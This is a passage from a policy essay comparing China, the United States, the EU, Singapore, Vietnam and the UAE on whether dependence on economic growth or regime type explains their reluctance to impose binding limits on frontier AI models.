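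Asia Society describes another obstacle, the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who can test frontier models mostly lack the power to stop one, while the agencies with that power can't do the tests. It expects the two sides to begin with narrow measures against dangers both already recognise, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to address loss of control later, if at all. Cyberattacks may be a poor place to start because each country accuses the other of them. Biological weapons look like a better starting point, since neither government wants terrorists to have them and a shared test for dangerous answers need not reveal how a model was built.

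### Can a one-party state carry out an AI treaty?

Some proposals for an AI treaty assume institutions that China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, for example, proposes a 20-year moratorium on developing superintelligence, with national regulators independent of politicians and able to shut down projects. Chinese regulators answer to the Party. If its leaders decided that a laboratory was too valuable to stop, no court could order the regulator to act, and a journalist who exposed the decision would risk prison.

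Local governments could weaken a treaty even if national leaders supported it. An official whose province had a famous AI laboratory would have reason to delay an inspection or accept a misleading test result, much as officials in foam-making districts warned factories about inspections. Companies could also hide work, perhaps by dividing a large training run among several data centres to keep each part below a reporting threshold.

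The counterargument is that the same central power makes enforcement easier once the leadership wants it. Beijing cracked down on CFC-11 without having to win a court case or persuade a legislature, and emissions fell within about two years of the first public evidence. In its campaign against smog, it sent inspection teams from the capital to bypass provincial officials who were protecting local industry. The Party could also tell its committees inside many technology companies to watch for violations.

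Frontier AI should be easier for Beijing to supervise than the foam industry. Illegal CFC-11 could come from small, hidden plants and went to foam workshops across the country, but only a few well-known companies can train a frontier model, and they need very large numbers of chips. Local cheating is therefore a smaller problem for an AI treaty than the CFC case might suggest. A bigger problem is that China's leaders might order or permit a violation themselves, because they expect AI to supply growth and military strength, whereas they had little to gain from illegal foam.

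China's rulers could also withdraw from an agreement as suddenly as they abandoned zero-Covid. Elected governments also withdraw from agreements, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But it gave six months' notice, as the treaty required, and a one-party state would find it easier to stop complying without telling anyone. China has accepted some outside checks in a sensitive industry. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear sites, but as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it chooses which ones. An AI agreement that let each government choose which laboratories to open would leave it free to cheat in the rest.

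## Do other governments behave in the same way?

If the need for growth makes China's leaders protective of AI, it should have the same effect on other governments that justify their rule by results. Elected governments also promise growth, and they can lose the next election if the economy is weak, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could survive a weak economy for years. Authoritarian governments therefore may not have the stronger motive to resist limits on AI.

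### Which governments claim to rule by results?

*Claiming the right to rule* (Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues, 2020) measured legitimation claims in 183 countries from 1900 to 2019. Experts on each country rated how far its government justified the system by performance (including growth, less poverty, honest government and security), by the leader's personal qualities, by law and procedure, and by ideology. The scale ran from 0 (not at all) to 4 (almost exclusively), and five or six experts typically rated each country in a given year.

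Experts use such scales differently, so one may give a 3 where another would give a 2. To correct for this, the researchers also had experts rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. If one expert rates all of these higher than other experts do, a statistical model lowers that expert's other scores to match. The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings seem unreliable.

Performance had the highest average of the four claims, at 2.15, though the others were close behind. Democracies used it more than autocracies did, and autocracies without multiparty elections, such as China, used it least. In an earlier release of the data, performance claims had a correlation of 0.44 with how democratic a country's elections were. Election quality therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in these claims, and many people would expect the correlation to be negative.

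China and Vietnam are one-party states, a group that claimed performance about as much as military and personal dictatorships did. Both countries also rely heavily on ideology. Singapore holds multiparty elections that the same party has won since independence, and governments of this kind tend to combine all four claims. The Gulf monarchies mainly promote the ruler, and monarchies in general claim performance less than other autocracies. Individual countries can differ from these group averages, however. *The Pandemic Was a Global Exam, and Our Country Came in First* (2023) shows how Saudi Arabia's government, media and supporters together turned the country's handling of Covid into an argument for its system of rule.

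Another expert survey, of 98 states between 1991 and 2010, produced a different order. On a scale from 0 to 5, performance claims averaged 3.48 in autocracies without national elections for the top office and 3.01 in flawed democracies. China's claims were among the strongest. The survey left out fully liberal democracies and covered only recent decades, which may explain the disagreement. Its ratings rested on as few as two experts per country, and Singapore's fell short of even that minimum.

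The larger dataset's scores for China also warrant caution. Only two or three experts had rated China for the 2019 release, and their scores for leader-based claims did not reflect Mao's personality cult.

Neither survey measures how much a government's legitimacy depends on results. A government may boast about growth because it has some, and an American president who boasts about jobs is usually defending an administration's record rather than the system of government. For AI policy, the important thing is what other claim to legitimacy a government would have if growth stopped, and a democracy would still have its elections.

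### Output legitimacy

The democratic version of performance legitimacy is usually called output legitimacy, a term from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens having a say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems effectively. He was writing largely about the European Union, where voters have only indirect influence over many decisions and institutions rely more heavily on output legitimacy.

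Ordinary people seem to value output at least as much. Democracy Without Borders describes an international survey of attitudes to democracy in which improving living standards was the most popular answer in 62% of countries, while freely choosing the government came first in only 10%.

However, a comparison of democracies over time found that people's satisfaction with democracy varied with the economy and violent crime, while their support for democracy as a system barely changed. Huntington's figures for Spain after Franco show the same pattern. Growth therefore protects the governing party much more than it protects the democratic system, but the governing party decides whether to restrict AI.

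### What American leaders think is at stake

In 2025 it looked as if the American economy would barely grow without AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported that the Harvard economist Jason Furman had subtracted investment in data centres and information technology from growth in the first half of the year and found almost no growth left.

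Furman's later estimate is much smaller, because it compares the economy with how it would have performed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 point of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output. A simulation in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), using the Federal Reserve's economic model, suggests that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total to about 0.6%. Together, the buildout and the share prices have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

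In the same model, an end to the boom and the loss of its stock-market gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after. That would hurt, but it would fall far short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is a single model.

A limit on frontier AI would probably do less damage than that, since companies would still need data centres to run the models they have. The main danger would be to share prices. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release, and their shares are worth so much because investors expect AI to keep improving.

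American leaders, like Chinese ones, are protecting growth that they expect from AI, most of which has not happened yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds small effects on productivity so far and small, mixed effects on jobs. Investors expect much larger effects. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of American GDP a year.

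However, they seldom give growth as their main reason. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of American reports. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but called losing the lead to China a national security threat. Both men made the rivalry view's arguments, which do not depend on concern about GDP.

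### Why an elected government may resist limits that voters favour

American voters are much less enthusiastic. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, one of five surveys that Our World in Data compares, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

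Most people in the United States want AI slowed down, but the government isn't doing it, partly because few people base their vote on AI. A government can therefore lose votes by doing something that most voters want. To take an example with invented percentages, suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 640 think AI is moving too fast, but only 3% of them would switch their vote to reward a government that limited it. The government gains 19 votes. If the limit hurts jobs or pension funds enough to drive away 3% of all voters, it loses 30. To gain more votes than it lost, it would need about 5% of the worried voters to switch.

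AI companies and their investors would notice any limit at once and have the money to oppose it. Voters would also find it hard to reward a government for a disaster that never happened.

Elections shorten a leader's horizon as well. Suppose, in the restriction condition, that the chance of a serious AI event is 10% over ten years. A one-party ruler who expects to govern for all ten years faces the whole 10%, but a president with a four-year term faces only about 4%. A rule that halves the risk of losing 30 points saves the ruler 1.5 points on average and the president 0.6. If slower growth takes 1 point from each, only the ruler restricts AI. Real presidents care about more than their own term, and although Trump can't legally run again, his party still has to contest elections. Still, the example shows that a government that depends less on growth for its legitimacy may have a stronger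 short-term reason to protect growth.

Public opinion outside the United States could also help explain why governments differ. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An Asian government that regulates AI lightly may just be doing what its people want.

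### American restrictions in 2026

Trump's administration has nevertheless restricted frontier models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face one in practice.

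On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the president. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

None of this slows the training of new models, and the government could drop most of it without changing a law. But the June order to Anthropic singled out the most capable models, which no binding Chinese rule does. The president rejects a slowdown in order to stay ahead of China, yet was willing to take two leading models off the market for almost three weeks. This is more consistent with a government that sees some models as a national security threat than with one that protects growth above everything else.

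Some American states have gone beyond the federal government. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York has fewer laboratories, and its law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting. Neither state limits how capable a model may be. New York's stricter deadline is consistent with the idea that governments ask more of industries they don't depend on, but New York also wrote its law later and could build on California's.

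### The European Union

The EU has the most extensive binding rules. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. Developers whose models pass a threshold of computing power must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that the European Commission recommends for meeting these duties lists loss of control as one of the risks, while China's 2025 testing standard does not.

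The EU has since loosened other parts of the Act through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which its parliament and member governments approved in June 2026. The table follows the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
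| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| New bans, including on apps that create fake nude images | None | December 2026 |

Supporters said the changes would protect Europe's competitiveness, which had worried its leaders since a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the aim was to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they mainly buy time.

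Besides worry about growth, late technical standards contributed to the delay. Companies were supposed to follow these standards when they built high-risk systems, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Even a government indifferent to growth might have hesitated to enforce the rules before the standards were ready.

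The EU's changes look a lot like recent Chinese policy. The EU gave industry more time to comply and, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes, simplified the duties of smaller organisations, while tightening restrictions on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. China exempted workplace uses from its rules on AI companions and strengthened the protection of children. If elected governments also ease rules for industry while tightening social protections, an authoritarian need for performance legitimacy isn't necessary to explain the combination.

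Unlike China, the EU has kept its duties on the most capable models. Those duties fall mostly on foreign companies, because Europe has few developers near the frontier. The best known is the French company Mistral. The EU also gets some credit for regulating, since it relies on output legitimacy and a famous law can count as an achievement in itself. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission calls the Act the first legal framework of its kind and says it "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

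### Singapore, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates

The governments of these three countries all base much of their legitimacy on prosperity, though each also relies on other claims. If dependence on growth were enough to make a government resist AI rules, all three would resist them.

Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and asks voters to judge it largely on competence and rising incomes. The government has preferred voluntary AI frameworks, which don't bind frontier developers, to a general law. It has been stricter about AI in politics, and in 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during election campaigns.

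Vietnam's Communist Party is closest to China's in ideology and organisation, and its growth target is even higher than China's, at least 10% a year from 2026 to 2030. Even so, Vietnam's legislature adopted a general AI law in December 2025, which China has not done. The law, which took effect in March 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest. Foreign companies that offer AI in Vietnam have to comply, but the duties depend mainly on how people use a system, so they do little about a powerful model that a laboratory abroad has not yet released.

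The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies. Its rulers share out oil wealth, appeal to tradition and national identity, and present AI as part of the post-oil economy. Tech Policy Press describes a "soft approach" across the Gulf, in which governments rely on non-binding strategies and ethical guidelines to avoid stifling innovation. The Emirati strategy, which runs to 2031, is one such non-binding strategy. The country has developed its own models, including the Falcon series, and is building very large data centres with American partners. It therefore has more to lose from a global limit on frontier AI than Singapore or Vietnam, even though its models are not among the best.

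A country without a frontier laboratory can regulate frontier AI strictly without giving up much growth, but a small country's rules also achieve little, because the laboratories can ignore them or stop selling there. The size of a country's market may therefore decide whether it is worth regulating other countries' laboratories. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the expected loss from an AI disaster is 3 points, as in the first section. If Singapore's rules removed 1% of the risk, they would save its government 0.03 points, too little to justify losing even 0.05 points because a few companies invest elsewhere. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a laboratory would rather comply than lose them. If the EU's rules removed 5% of the risk, they would save 0.15 points, enough to justify a loss of 0.1.

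### Regime type, growth and a frontier industry

The table puts the six cases side by side. The second and third columns are rough judgements.

| Government | Can voters remove it? | Does the system depend on growth? | Leading frontier laboratories? | Binding duties aimed at the most capable models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | Considerably | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes | Little | Yes | In some states, and by federal order in June 2026 |
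| European Union | Yes | Partly | Few | Yes |
| Singapore | In principle | Considerably | No | No |
| Vietnam | No | Considerably | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Considerably | No, but it has developers and data centres | No |

The table fits both the legitimacy account and a rival explanation. The four governments that depend considerably on growth have no binding duties aimed at the most capable models, while the other two have at least some. But those four are also the governments that voters cannot remove, or never have, so the same rows fit the view that independent courts, a free press and campaign groups produce AI rules.

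To separate the two explanations, we would need an authoritarian government that had frontier laboratories but based its rule on religion or tradition, or a democracy whose whole political system would be in danger if growth stopped. No country with frontier laboratories fits either description. Adding more countries would not help much, because nearly all of them would lack such laboratories.

China and Vietnam have similar political systems and similar promises to keep, but only Vietnam, which has no frontier AI industry to protect, has a general AI law. The EU and the United States are both democratic, but the EU, which has few leading laboratories, has the stricter law at the national or union-wide level. Both pairs suggest that having a frontier industry makes a government more reluctant to regulate it. However, Singapore has no such industry and hasn't regulated AI, so lacking one is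 not enough to produce strict rules. The two countries with the leading laboratories are also each other's main rival, so rivalry could explain their reluctance too.

Comparing the United States and China comes closest to the test set out earlier, which was whether an elected government makes the same choices as an authoritarian one when both have a similar rival and similar beliefs about AI. Neither has capped the training of frontier models, and leaders in both say they must not fall behind. This counts against the claim that limits on frontier AI are mainly an authoritarian problem. But the two governments' beliefs differ, since talk of superintelligence is much more common in Washington than in Beijing, and their choices have not been identical. If beliefs about superintelligence led to the American interventions of June 2026, China might act similarly once its leaders shared them, but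 it might not if the interventions came from the pressure of a free press and worried voters.
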